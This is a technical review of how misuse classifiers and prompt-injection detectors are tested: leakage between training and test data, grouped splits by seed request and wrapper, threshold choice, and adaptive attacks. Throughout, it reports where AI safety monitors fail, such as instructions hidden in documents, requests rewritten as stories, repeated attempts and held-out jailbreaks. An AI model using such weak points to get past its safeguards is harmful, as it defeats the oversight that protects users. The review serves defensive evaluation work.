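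Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may also have trained on some of the public prompts, but acknowledges that this is unproven. The 57.2 points combine any such leakage with the effects of a new author, a different style of attack and a different mix of labels. A fairer test for leakage would compare public requests with new ones of the same kind and equal directness.

Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how small the drop is, and ranks Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B best for this reason. But a model that does badly on both sets will also have a small drop. The new set also favours models that flag a lot, since flagging every prompt would be 93 percent accurate. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B wrongly flagged about 26 percent of all harmless prompts, compared with at most 9 percent for Qwen3Guard.

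### A fixed threshold on other kinds of attack

Developers usually set a threshold on one dataset and then keep using that threshold. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how three published prompt-injection detectors perform when the kind of attack changes. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of the harmless prompts in deepset, then left it unchanged. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed. ProtectAI-v2 is from ProtectAI, and the other two are Meta models of different sizes.

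| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (deepset) | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Harmful content hidden in a document | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Hidden instructions to change the model's output | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |

The detectors did best on jailbreaks, which are close to what they were designed to catch. They missed more than half of the attacks in deepset, the dataset used to set the threshold. The threshold also did not keep false positives at 1 percent on other data. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40 percent of the harmless documents.

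Resetting the threshold would not have solved the problem. When Biswas set a new threshold that flagged 1 percent of the harmless documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed 98 to 99 percent of the attacks hidden in documents. Its AUC on these attacks was 0.42 to 0.44, worse than the 0.5 expected from random scores. The larger Prompt-Guard model had an AUC of 0.89 on hidden harmful content but would still have missed 68 percent of it at the same 1 percent false positive rate.

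Biswas found no near-duplicates between the three test datasets checked, which included the sources of the direct and hidden attacks, so the results mainly reflect differences between attacks. But Biswas compared these datasets only with one another, not with the detectors' training data. Biswas also did not check the jailbreak dataset, so leakage might explain part of the good result there.

In a smaller experiment, Biswas gave the detectors the same instructions alone and inserted into documents. For harmlessly worded instructions that would take over the model's task, ProtectAI-v2's average score fell from 0.52 alone to 0.07 in a document. Neither a new author nor a new seed can explain the fall, since the instructions were identical. The larger Prompt-Guard scored them near zero in both settings.

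The title refers to another finding, that the detectors gave most missed attacks scores close to zero. On hidden harmful content, the larger Prompt-Guard had a calibration error (how far scores differ from the actual frequency of attacks) of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The share of attacks missed is more informative than the second figure, because even a well-calibrated detector gives low scores to attacks that it can't distinguish from common harmless text. Biswas also notes that the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack necessarily had a low score.

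### Later jailbreaks from the same sources

The drop can be much smaller when the sources stay the same and only the date changes. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. The researchers compare this with the way malware detectors decline over time. Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions, without new human labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 4 percent to 0.3 percent at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

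The researchers built part of the dataset by drawing jailbreaks for each day from an archived website, with popular ones more likely to be drawn, so many of the later jailbreaks were probably not new to the detector. The result is therefore weak evidence about recall on entirely new templates.

### Which results isolate shared origin?

A misuse classifier experiment comparable to a malware family split would remove relatives of the test samples from the training data and keep the attack types, labelling rules and writing style the same, whereas the experiments above change other things.

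| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Fomin, one dataset held out | Source, seeds and format, and often attack type and labelling rules |
| Fomin, whole category held out | Attack type and closely similar requests, beyond the change of source |
| Wang and colleagues, unseen datasets | Source and phrasing, after training in which source and label coincided |
| Young, new prompts | Author, style of attack, share of harmless prompts and possibly leakage |
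| Biswas, fixed threshold | Mainly attack type and setting |
| Biswas, same instructions inside documents | Setting only |
| *JailbreaksOverTime*, later months | Date, with many templates probably repeated |

In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe a method that comes closer to isolating the effect of shared origin. They developed it to test their own detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets. They run five-fold cross-validation twice, with the same model, features and tuning procedure. One run assigns samples to folds individually, and the other keeps near-duplicates in the same fold. Both keep the share of attacks similar in every fold, so the difference in F1 between them should mainly reflect leakage.

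Two texts count as near-duplicates if the five-character sequences they have in common make up at least about 80 percent of those found in either text. This test catches small edits but would miss most paraphrases, and it could miss that two prompts contain the same request if one surrounds it with a long wrapper. A small difference between the runs would therefore show that near-copies have little effect, but the effect of shared seeds would still be unknown.

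Another of Goehausen and Sousa's checks cannot detect leakage. They shuffle the correct labels after the detector has made its predictions, and take a chance-level score as evidence that it has not memorised samples. But a detector that had memorised every test sample would also score at chance against shuffled labels. They also mention retraining the detector on shuffled labels, which would be more informative, because the detector could then beat chance only if copies of test samples carried the same shuffled label in training.

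Goehausen and Sousa also hold out each dataset in turn, which allows the total drop to be divided into two parts:

random-split score − held-out-dataset score = (random-split score − grouped score) + (grouped score − held-out-dataset score)

The first part estimates the effect of related samples, and the second estimates the effect of new sources, attack types and labelling rules. The division is approximate because holding out a dataset also changes how much training data remains. Researchers would have to group prompts by seed request instead of by near-identical text to make the first part comparable to a malware family split.

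## How do developers test the cyber-misuse classifiers they deploy?

Google DeepMind has published a detailed account of how it tests cyber-misuse classifiers. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google later added to Gemini. They kept new formats and a different source of harmless traffic out of training, but they describe no general check for rewritten versions of the same harmful request. The error rates below are for the research probes because the paper reports none for the deployed ones.

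### What did Google DeepMind hold out?

The study has four types of harmless data and five types of harmful data.

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless: short cybersecurity questions | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless: longer conversations about cybersecurity | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless: ordinary requests in very long prompts | no | no | yes |
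| Harmful: short attack requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful: conversations that gradually turn malicious | yes | no | yes |
| Harmful: attack requests in very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Harmful: attack requests in known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Harmful: attack requests rewritten as stories | no | no | yes |

The ordinary short prompts used for training come from one Google product and those used for validation and testing come from another, so a probe can't keep its false positive rate low just by recognising the product it was trained on. The validation prompts are unrelated to coding, while the test prompts are all about coding. The paper has no matching test on new traffic from the training product, so the effect of changing products is unknown.

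The short attack requests are less clearly separated. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled them. Kramár and colleagues state that no prompt appears in more than one of the three sets, which rules out exact copies. But they don't describe checking the short requests for paraphrases or keeping requests for the same attack technique in the same set. The training set could therefore contain one question about SQL injection and the test set another, worded differently.

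The researchers checked the long prompts more strictly. Each one is a short harmful request inserted into a large amount of code, so comparing whole prompts would not reveal that the same request was also in the training data. They instead compared what they call stems, apparently the short requests themselves. They removed the 1,711 of 2,147 long prompts (80 percent) that matched a stem in the training data, leaving 436. This is close to a split by seed request, although the check might still miss a paraphrased stem.

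The paper's appendix is inconsistent about the long prompts. One table still counts all 2,147 and assigns a fifth of them, and a fifth of the jailbreaks, to validation, although the main text reserves both types for testing. The published error rates suggest that the researchers used the filtered set of 436 long prompts. Nearly all the percentages for long attacks correspond to a whole number of attacks out of 231, which would fit a test set drawn from those 436 but not the table's test set of 1,718. It is less clear whether any long prompts or jailbreaks influenced the choice of threshold.

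### How did the researchers set the threshold?

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on the validation data:

validation error = Σ wᵢ·errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Each errorᵢ is the share of one type of data that the probe misclassifies. The weight wᵢ is 50 for ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for attacks and 2 for harmless cybersecurity prompts. According to the main text, validation uses only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, which reduces the formula to

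validation error = (50 × false positive rate + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

A lower threshold that raised the false positive rate by 0.2 points would therefore be worthwhile only if it reduced the share of missed attacks by more than 2 points. The researchers chose this weighting because real attacks are rare.

The weights have a large effect on the results. The researchers raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 because the probes were missing too many. With a weight of 1, the design they eventually selected missed 16.7 percent of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of ordinary short prompts. With a weight of 5, it missed 8.6 percent and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent. The researchers disclosed this change and published both sets of results.

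They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This modestly reduced the weighted test error, by a median of 0.3 points. Some discarded versions would have done much better on the test data, and were probably rejected because the validation data covered so few of the types in the test.

Some choices depended on test data or closely similar data. The researchers selected their main probe over one with a slightly lower test error because its results were less uncertain. They also searched for new probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The score included errors on some long prompts, so the long-prompt test was not entirely independent for those designs.

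### How much did the error rates vary?

The table compares the simple linear probe with the selected probe and a prompted version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test data | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Requests in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
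| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Cybersecurity conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |

On a test set of 231 long attacks, the linear probe would have missed 229, while the selected probe would have missed 7. The linear probe fails because it averages over the whole prompt. The long harmless prompts have more than 900,000 tokens on average. In a prompt of that length, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 1/9,000 of the average, so even a very high score for the request barely changes the result.

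The selected probe scores every run of ten consecutive tokens separately and keeps the highest result:

score = maximum over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), summed over j = t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a weight that the probe calculates from that token's activations. One suspicious passage is enough to raise the probe's overall score, no matter how much harmless code surrounds it.

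The selected probe caught nearly all the same long attacks without training on long prompts, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the linear probe's failure. Splitting the prompts by seed request would not have revealed this weakness if they had all been short. Another type of probe, trained directly on long prompts, missed only 1.34 percent of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

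The jailbreak results are harder to interpret. The researchers applied a list of published jailbreaks to the short attacks in the test set, producing 17,108 prompts from about 431 attacks, or about 40 versions of each. The selected probe missed a smaller share of these than of the plain requests, possibly because it reacts to the unusual wording of a jailbreak as well as to the request inside. None of the test sets contains harmless requests written with the same jailbreaks, so the results don't show how often the probe would flag them.

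Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short test attack as part of a story. The researchers counted a rewrite as successful only if it got past the classifier and the monitored model then gave an answer that another model judged harmful. The selected probe did far worse on the stories than on the plain requests, even though both sets were based on the same attacks.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a useful comparison because it wasn't trained on the labelled examples, so its errors give some idea of how difficult each test is. It tied with the selected probe on short attacks but missed about half as many conversations and stories as the probe did. Short attacks were the most common type in the probe's training data, with 1,928 examples, compared with only 41 malicious conversations. Part of the probe's performance on short requests may come from their similarity to its training data. But the probe also did better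 than Flash on long prompts and jailbreaks, which were absent from its training data, so similarity can't explain all of the results.

### Anthropic's split by person

Anthropic's most detailed published test uses different people's work for training and testing, but it concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyber misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's original system, which was trained on synthetic examples that language models generated from written rules about harmful and permitted content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people hired to try to get past the safeguards. None of these red-teamers' work had been in the training data.

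As with a split by threat actor or account, related requests can still end up on both sides, because two people can ask the same question or use the same public jailbreak. In the study's live tests, all participants tried to get answers to the same eight questions. If the red-teamers who produced the training and test exchanges also shared a set of questions, the training data could cover the subject of every test request.

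The best probe let about 1.4 percent of these attacks succeed when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Cunningham and colleagues then combined the probe with a larger classifier, choosing the weight of each to minimise successful attacks on the test set. This could make the combination look better than it is, but probably only slightly, because they report that equal weights did nearly as well.

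Live attacks can't have been copied into the training data beforehand, although attackers can still reuse familiar methods. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious weakness, defined as a method that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. That is a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. One success is too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend to about 0.028 per thousand, so these figures alone don't establish that the final system is more robust.

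To test how the final system handles harmless use, the researchers ran it on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05 percent of requests, which is a realistic estimate of how often it would interrupt users, though some of the flagged requests may have been harmful.

### What does Anthropic disclose about its cyber classifiers?

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar system for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. Anthropic trained the system on harmful cyber exchanges, versions of those exchanges altered to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks generated by automated red-teamers. The training data therefore contain many related examples, so it is important to know how the company chose its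 test data.

| Test | Source of the test data | Stated relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recall across categories of cyber harm | Harmful examples from each category | None given |
| Searches for software flaws | User traffic sampled from monitoring probes and labelled by a language model | None given |
| Defensive coding | Traffic from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, labelled by a language model | None given |
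| Automated attacks | A language model that adapts its attacks after being blocked | None given, though automated attacks were also used in training |
| External red-teaming | Attacks by three outside organisations | None given, though two organisations reused tasks from earlier releases |

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the first test, meaning they caught essentially every harmful example. The classifiers could be excellent at catching new harmful requests, or the test data could closely resemble the training data. Knowing whether the two sets share seed requests would help distinguish these explanations.

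Another limitation of the test on searches for software flaws is that its samples come from monitoring probes, so it may lack harmful requests that those probes missed. If the deployed probe misses similar requests, recall on this sample will be higher than recall on all harmful traffic. The test is better suited to comparing how often different versions block legitimate work, which is its main use in the card.

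The external tests are more independent because the attackers work for other organisations. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker, using tasks the company had created independently, obtained useful information for 2 of 200 queries. These results apply to the whole product, in which the model can refuse a request that the classifier missed, so they don't give the classifier's own recall.

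Reusing tasks makes successive releases easier to compare. But Anthropic also tests its models to find and fix jailbreaks. If the company used earlier attacks on those tasks to improve its classifiers, a later test would partly measure how well the fixes work, even if the outside testers wrote all new prompts.

### How does OpenAI use held-out attackers?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes explicitly splitting jailbreak prompts by the language model that wrote them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on fixed sets of these prompts covering cybersecurity, biology and violence. In each set, half the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. A separate test used attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the training attackers.

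These tests measure whether GPT-6 Astra itself refuses, with its external classifiers switched off, so they provide no evidence about the recall of OpenAI's misuse monitors, which the card covers separately. The same design could be used to test a classifier. Comparing its recall on prompts from attackers included in its training data and attackers left out would show how much it depends on the style of the attackers it trained on. Both groups would need to write prompts for the same requests. Those requests would also have to be absent from the training data, because two attacker models can produce different versions of the same seed request.

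OpenAI also runs a cybersecurity test that averages the model's safety scores over eight sources: three sets of production chats, two synthetic environments in which the model acts as an agent, and three partly synthetic environments based on records of real use. OpenAI trains the model in partly synthetic environments too. Unless each record is used only for training or only for testing, two environments based on the same record could be split between training and testing, much like two versions of one seed request.

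### An open guardrail tested on its own source

Developers who can't build their own classifier can use an open guardrail model. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) present a small one that covers harmful content in general. They trained it on WildGuardTrain and tested it on nine benchmarks, including WildGuardTest, which has the same creators as WildGuardTrain.

The table compares F1 on WildGuardTest with F1 on OpenAI Moderation, a dataset from another source, for GLiGuard and other guardrails in the study.

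| Guardrail model | WildGuardTest | OpenAI Moderation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 87.5 | 69.0 | 18.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 88.9 | 72.1 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.9 | 68.8 | 20.1 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 81.6 | 81.0 | 0.6 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 73.0 | 73.5 | −0.5 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 54.3 | 80.5 | −26.2 |

ShieldGemma did much better on OpenAI Moderation than on WildGuardTest, so OpenAI Moderation isn't harder for every model. GLiGuard may do well on WildGuardTest because it has learned that source's definition of harmful, because some test prompts resemble its training prompts, or both. F1 could also differ if the datasets contain different shares of harmful prompts.

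Prompts from an unfamiliar source are not always harder to classify. On the other three sets of prompts, GLiGuard scored 85.2 (Aegis 2.0), 97.7 (SimpleSafetyTests) and 99.0 (HarmBench). Its average over the four prompt benchmarks from other sources was 87.7, almost the same as its score on WildGuardTest. However, HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so it does not penalise a guardrail that flags too much.

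Zaratiana and colleagues also used the benchmark results to decide how GLiGuard should combine its predictions. They compared several rules and adopted one that flags a prompt if GLiGuard classifies it as unsafe or assigns it to a harm category. Compared with using the safety classification alone, this rule raised the average F1 on prompts from 87.0 to 87.7 but lowered the score on OpenAI Moderation from 73.0 to 69.0. It also widened the gap between WildGuardTest and OpenAI Moderation from 14.4 to 18.5 points, so the choice of rule accounts for about a fifth of the gap.

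## Should the malware rule govern tests of misuse classifiers?

The malware rule is appropriate for testing the claim that a classifier will catch attacks with no relatives in its training data. Developers also make other claims about misuse classifiers, and a split by family would measure the wrong thing for some of them.

### The case for keeping related requests together

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) applies the malware rule to prompt injections. It assigns all paraphrases and obfuscated versions of a source prompt to the same set, whether training, validation or test, to keep related prompts from inflating test scores.

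The growing use of synthetic data strengthens the case for splitting by family. A language model can rewrite a request far faster than a person can think of a new one, so synthetic datasets tend to contain many variants of the same request. For PIDS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini rewrote every harmless prompt taken from public collections, in one to three rounds. It also produced three paraphrases of each source prompt for the two scarcest types of attack.

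Related prompts can also appear under different dataset names. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a classifier trained on one public dataset and a test with 100 jailbreaks from the In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts collection. The jailbreaks in the training dataset came from the same collection, so some test prompts could be copies of training prompts unless the researchers removed the duplicates. Researchers can find this kind of overlap by tracing each prompt to its origin, but not by comparing dataset names.

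Leakage can also lead a developer to choose the worse classifier, as Liu and colleagues found with Android malware. No published experiment appears to show that shared seed requests have this effect on misuse classifiers, so this part of the case is inferred from malware. But *JailbreaksOverTime* did find that the better of two detectors depended on whether the attacks were familiar. One detector was a classifier retrained on its own predictions. The other, called active monitoring, takes the suspected jailbreak out of a prompt, attaches it to other harmful questions, and checks whether a language model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the classifier missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks and active monitoring missed 4.1 percent. But active monitoring caught more of the jailbreaks from two automated methods that were absent from the training data. A developer who saw only the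 first comparison would choose the classifier, even though active monitoring copes better with new attacks.

### Real traffic repeats known attacks

*JailbreaksOverTime* also makes the best argument for splitting by date. It compares jailbreak detectors with antivirus software, which has to stop known attacks and, ideally, some new ones. Users discover a jailbreak, share it, and adopt it widely if it works. If most of next month's attacks are copies of existing ones, a test that excludes all copies will underestimate how many the classifier catches. The paper says testing on AI companies' own traffic would be better, but privacy restrictions rule this out.

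Environmental scientists have had the same dispute about maps. They measure something, such as the amount of plant material in a forest, at a limited number of sites and train a model to predict it everywhere else. Neighbouring sites tend to be alike, as variants of a malware family are. Random cross-validation puts neighbours in both training and test data, while spatial cross-validation usually holds out whole blocks of land. In a study of central African forests, the share of variation the model explained ranged from 14 to 53 percent, depending on the evaluation method. Wadoux and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers should avoid spatial cross-validation altogether, because it makes the test harder than the real task.

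In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated and extended the simulation behind that argument. Random cross-validation estimated accuracy well when the measured sites were spread randomly over the map, but overestimated it when they were clustered. Spatial cross-validation underestimated accuracy when the sites covered the map evenly, and was better suited to predictions for a new region. They recommend choosing test points that are as far from the training points as the places the model will have to predict.

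Applying this advice to misuse classifiers is an inference, but a natural one. A developer would measure how closely live traffic resembles the training data and build a test with a similar mixture of near-copies, distant relatives and unrelated requests. A random split of a public dataset is unlikely to produce that mixture. MalwareBench contains 11 versions of each request because its creators used 11 wrappers, a number unrelated to how often real users repeat a request. Splitting real traffic by date comes much closer to the live mixture, as it does for malware.

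However, as with malware, good average recall can hide failures on rare new attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* introduces active monitoring because retraining a classifier on its own predictions fails when a jailbreak is completely new. Developers who use a date split should report recall separately for requests unrelated to any from before the split date.

### Would anyone leave a prohibited category out of training?

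A company that prohibits help with ransomware will presumably train its classifier on ransomware requests. A test that removes all of those requests from training measures a classifier that the company would never release. Nobody appears to have published this objection explicitly, but it fits how some developers work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail in commercial use that its developers update as new threats appear. For each of six new threats, they start the update with 30 or more examples and draw the test set from other examples. The test therefore measures recall on new examples of a threat that the developers have already identified.

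This is a good objection to holding out broad categories, but it does not apply to splitting by seed request, which can leave every category in the training data. Holding out individual examples cannot replace a seed split, because paraphrases of the same request could end up in both the training and test data.

Developers sometimes leave kinds of input that they expect to encounter out of their training data. Kramár and colleagues intentionally trained most of their probes without very long prompts because of the computation required. A category may also gain new members after training. A classifier trained on thousands of cyberattack requests has no examples of a technique that attackers invent next year. Holding out a narrow technique realistically imitates the period between the technique's first use and its first labelled example, even if the broad category is familiar.

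Holding out a kind of attack doesn't necessarily produce a low score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four sets of attacks out of training in turn. Average recall on the missing set was 99.98 percent, with no false positives. All four sets have the same aim, so this is good evidence that AdvGuard can recognise a familiar aim in a new form, but weak evidence about unfamiliar aims.

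### Groups that overlap

Researchers disagree about which related examples to keep on the same side of a train-test split. Shire and Kim keep all versions of a source prompt together. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports no near-duplicate texts across its split, but deliberately lets the same attack templates appear in both training and test data. Fomin prefers to hold out datasets because scores varied more between datasets within an attack category than between categories. Each approach keeps some related examples from appearing on both sides of the split, but may miss others.

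Attack categories are also hard to separate. Shire and Kim sort injections into six types, including role-play and data theft, and acknowledge that one prompt can have features of several. Their software checks the types in a fixed order and assigns each prompt to the first that matches. When two people independently classified 150 of the prompts, they agreed on 81 percent.

Malware researchers also disagree about where one family ends and another begins, but they still learn something from splitting by family. Requests may not need a single definition of family, because researchers can vary the seed and the wrapper separately. For example, MalwareBench has 320 seeds and 11 wrappers, which would allow the following hypothetical split.

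| | 9 wrappers used in training | 2 new wrappers |
|---|---|---|
| **256 seeds used in training** | 2,304 prompts (the training set) | 512 test prompts |
| **64 new seeds** | 576 test prompts | 128 test prompts |

The classifier has trouble with new requests if recall is low for new seeds in familiar wrappers, and with new disguises if recall is low for familiar seeds in new wrappers. The disadvantage is that only 128 prompts have both a new seed and a new wrapper, and they come from 64 seeds. The split also assumes that the seeds are unrelated to one another, and that the wrappers are too.

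### Pretraining exposure

The pretraining data for the language model underneath a guardrail or probe may have included public test requests, such as those in AdvBench, and splitting the labelled examples afterwards cannot undo that exposure. The exposure is also hard to prove, as Young acknowledges about the guardrails that did worse on newly written prompts.

Pretraining exposure limits what a grouped test can show, but the test is still useful. A model that saw a harmful request in ordinary web text may not have learned how the developer would label it, whereas a labelled paraphrase of a test request in the fine-tuning data gives it the answer directly. A seed split keeps such paraphrases out of the fine-tuning data. The classifier's recall on public requests is also relevant if the claim is about people who copy them.

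The greater danger is that a grouped split gives false reassurance, because it controls only the labelled training data. If the underlying model has memorised every public request, along with descriptions of it as harmful, the classifier may do almost as well on held-out seeds as on familiar ones. The developer may then conclude that related requests barely affect the score. This scenario is an inference from how grouped splits work.

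A better test would use unpublished requests written after the pretraining data was collected. These requests should match the public ones in subject and directness, which Young's deliberately subtle prompts did not do.

### Does a prompted classifier have a training set?

Kramár and colleagues prompted their classifiers with fixed instructions that colleagues had supplied, so there was no training set to separate from the test set. But developers often revise the instructions after looking at mistakes, and the wording can greatly affect the results. When Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four sets of instructions for recognising attacks, recall on indirect prompt injections ranged from 11 to 93 percent and the false positive rate from 0.5 to 18.9 percent. If a developer picks the best wording using the test data, the test score will be too high, even though the model's parameters never change.

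Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, therefore divide the data into three parts. They use the first to write the instructions, the second to choose instructions whose share of missed attacks is reliably below a chosen limit, and the third for the final test. For the second step, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of missed attacks. If a classifier misses none of m independent attacks, the bound at 90 percent confidence is

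upper bound = 1 − 0.1^(1/m)

With 100 attacks, the bound is 2.3 percent. But if those attacks are ten versions of each of ten requests, and the classifier always treats versions of the same request alike, the test contains only ten independent results and the bound rises to 20.6 percent. Related attacks can make a guarantee look much stronger than it is, even if none of them appeared in the data used to write the instructions.

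Jawad and colleagues' guarantee assumes independent samples. They removed exact duplicates and then split each dataset at random, but many samples in one dataset, BIPIA, probably share the same attack instructions and so may not be independent. This criticism is an inference because they don't discuss the problem, although they warn that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate the guarantee. The malware rule therefore seems to apply to prompted classifiers too, if developers treat the examples they used to write and choose the classifier's prompt as training data.

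### Held-out tests and adversarial tests

A held-out test measures how many attacks a classifier misses in a fixed collection. An attacker can look for whichever method works best and try again after each failure. The two quantities are

average miss rate = the share of attacks missed in the collection

worst-case miss rate = the highest share missed under any method available to the attacker

A stricter split gives a better estimate of a classifier's average performance on new attacks, but doesn't estimate its worst case. Fomin advocates holding out whole datasets, but says that this does not measure robustness to adaptive attackers. As evidence that ordinary tests can mislead, Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences. Kramár and colleagues also report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

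Even simple repetition can defeat a classifier that does fairly well in an ordinary test. If each attempt had an independent probability p of getting through, the chance of at least one success in N attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Jawad and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on the BIPIA benchmark, using GPT-4o-mini as the classifier. They tuned its instructions with MIPROv2, a standard method that maximises average performance. The classifier missed 37 percent of attacks in the ordinary test, but when attackers had 40 attempts, 80 percent of the attacks succeeded.

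With the strictest instructions from Jawad and colleagues' own search method, the classifier missed 2 percent of attacks in the ordinary test and at most 7 percent after 100 attempts. This is far below the 87 percent the formula predicts, so repeated attempts at the same attack evidently tend to fail together. However, these instructions also blocked 42 percent of harmless inputs. Because the formula can be this far off, developers need to measure the effect of repeated attempts directly.

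Reusing published attacks is also a weaker test than designing attacks against the classifier itself. *Beyond AUROC* attached published suffixes, unchanged, to its 850 requests, whereas an attacker could optimise a new suffix for each request and each detector.

Fomin recommends using both held-out and adversarial tests. Held-out tests are easy to run and repeat, and a classifier that misses many new requests from people who aren't trying to evade it is unlikely to stop people who are. A classifier that scores well on held-out tests should therefore go on to adversarial testing.

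### Which split fits which claim?

Even a strict seed split cannot support every claim about a classifier. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on Shire and Kim's split but wrongly flagged about a third of 872 harmless security-related prompts from other public sources. Another detector in the study, DistilBERT, caught 43.5 percent of attacks in prompts about code but nearly all attacks in the other subject areas tested.

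Developers also need to say whether a claim is about one classifier or the whole system around it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) studied a gateway that screens AI agents' tool calls in several stages, one of which uses a neural classifier to judge borderline cases. Because of the gateway's other rules, this classifier's verdicts could affect at most 152 of 25,000 prompts, and replacing it with a much stronger one barely changed the results. Testing the classifier alone would have been a poor way to judge how well the gateway worked.

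The table applies the arguments above to the claims a developer might make.

| Deployment claim | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| It will catch most attacks in next month's traffic | Train on earlier traffic and test on later traffic, keeping the natural rate of repetition | Average recall can hide failures on new attacks |
| It catches new requests in familiar categories | Hold out whole seed requests with all their rewrites and translations | Wrappers may be familiar |
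| It catches familiar requests in new disguises | Hold out whole groups of related wrappers | Seed requests are familiar |
| It catches new requests in new disguises | Hold out seeds and wrappers together | Few test prompts meet both conditions |
| It works on data from an unfamiliar source | Hold out each source dataset, after checking for shared origins | Attack types and labelling rules may change too |
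| It catches a kind of attack that nobody has labelled yet | Hold out a whole technique or category | The test is artificial if the developer already has examples |
| It rarely blocks legitimate users | Test on recent harmless traffic from accounts absent from training, including security work | Results may differ on another product |
| Its score does not depend on public prompts seen in pretraining | Use unpublished requests written after the pretraining data was collected | New requests may differ in style or difficulty |
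| Its written instructions work on new requests | Use separate seed groups to write the instructions, choose between them and run the final test | Pretraining exposure remains possible |
| The whole system blocks new attacks | Run held-out seed groups through the complete system | The result does not give the classifier's own recall |
| It withstands determined attackers | Let red-teamers adapt their attacks to the live system, since no fixed split can test this | A failure to find a weakness does not prove that none exists |

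## How can a grouped test of a misuse classifier be built and reported?

Suppose a developer has 320 seed requests for malicious code and 11 wrappers, as in MalwareBench. If each seed appears exactly once in each wrapper (full crossing), there are 3,520 prompts.

The developer has to split the seeds and the wrappers separately, because applying the malware rule by keeping together any prompts that share a seed or a wrapper would put all 3,520 prompts in one group. For example, seed 1 in wrapper B shares a seed with seed 1 in wrapper A and a wrapper with seed 2 in wrapper B, so all three belong to the same group. Chains like this connect every prompt in the dataset, much as false similarity links can merge unrelated malware families.

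### Splitting seeds and wrappers separately

The developer first merges near-duplicate seeds and closely related wrappers (the example assumes none need merging), then assigns 256 seeds and 8 wrappers to training and the other 64 seeds and 3 wrappers to testing. This gives four cells, as in the earlier MalwareBench example, but holding out three wrappers instead of two raises the number of prompts with both a new seed and a new wrapper from 128 to 192.

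| Seeds | Wrappers | Prompts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 known | 8 known | 2,048 | Training |
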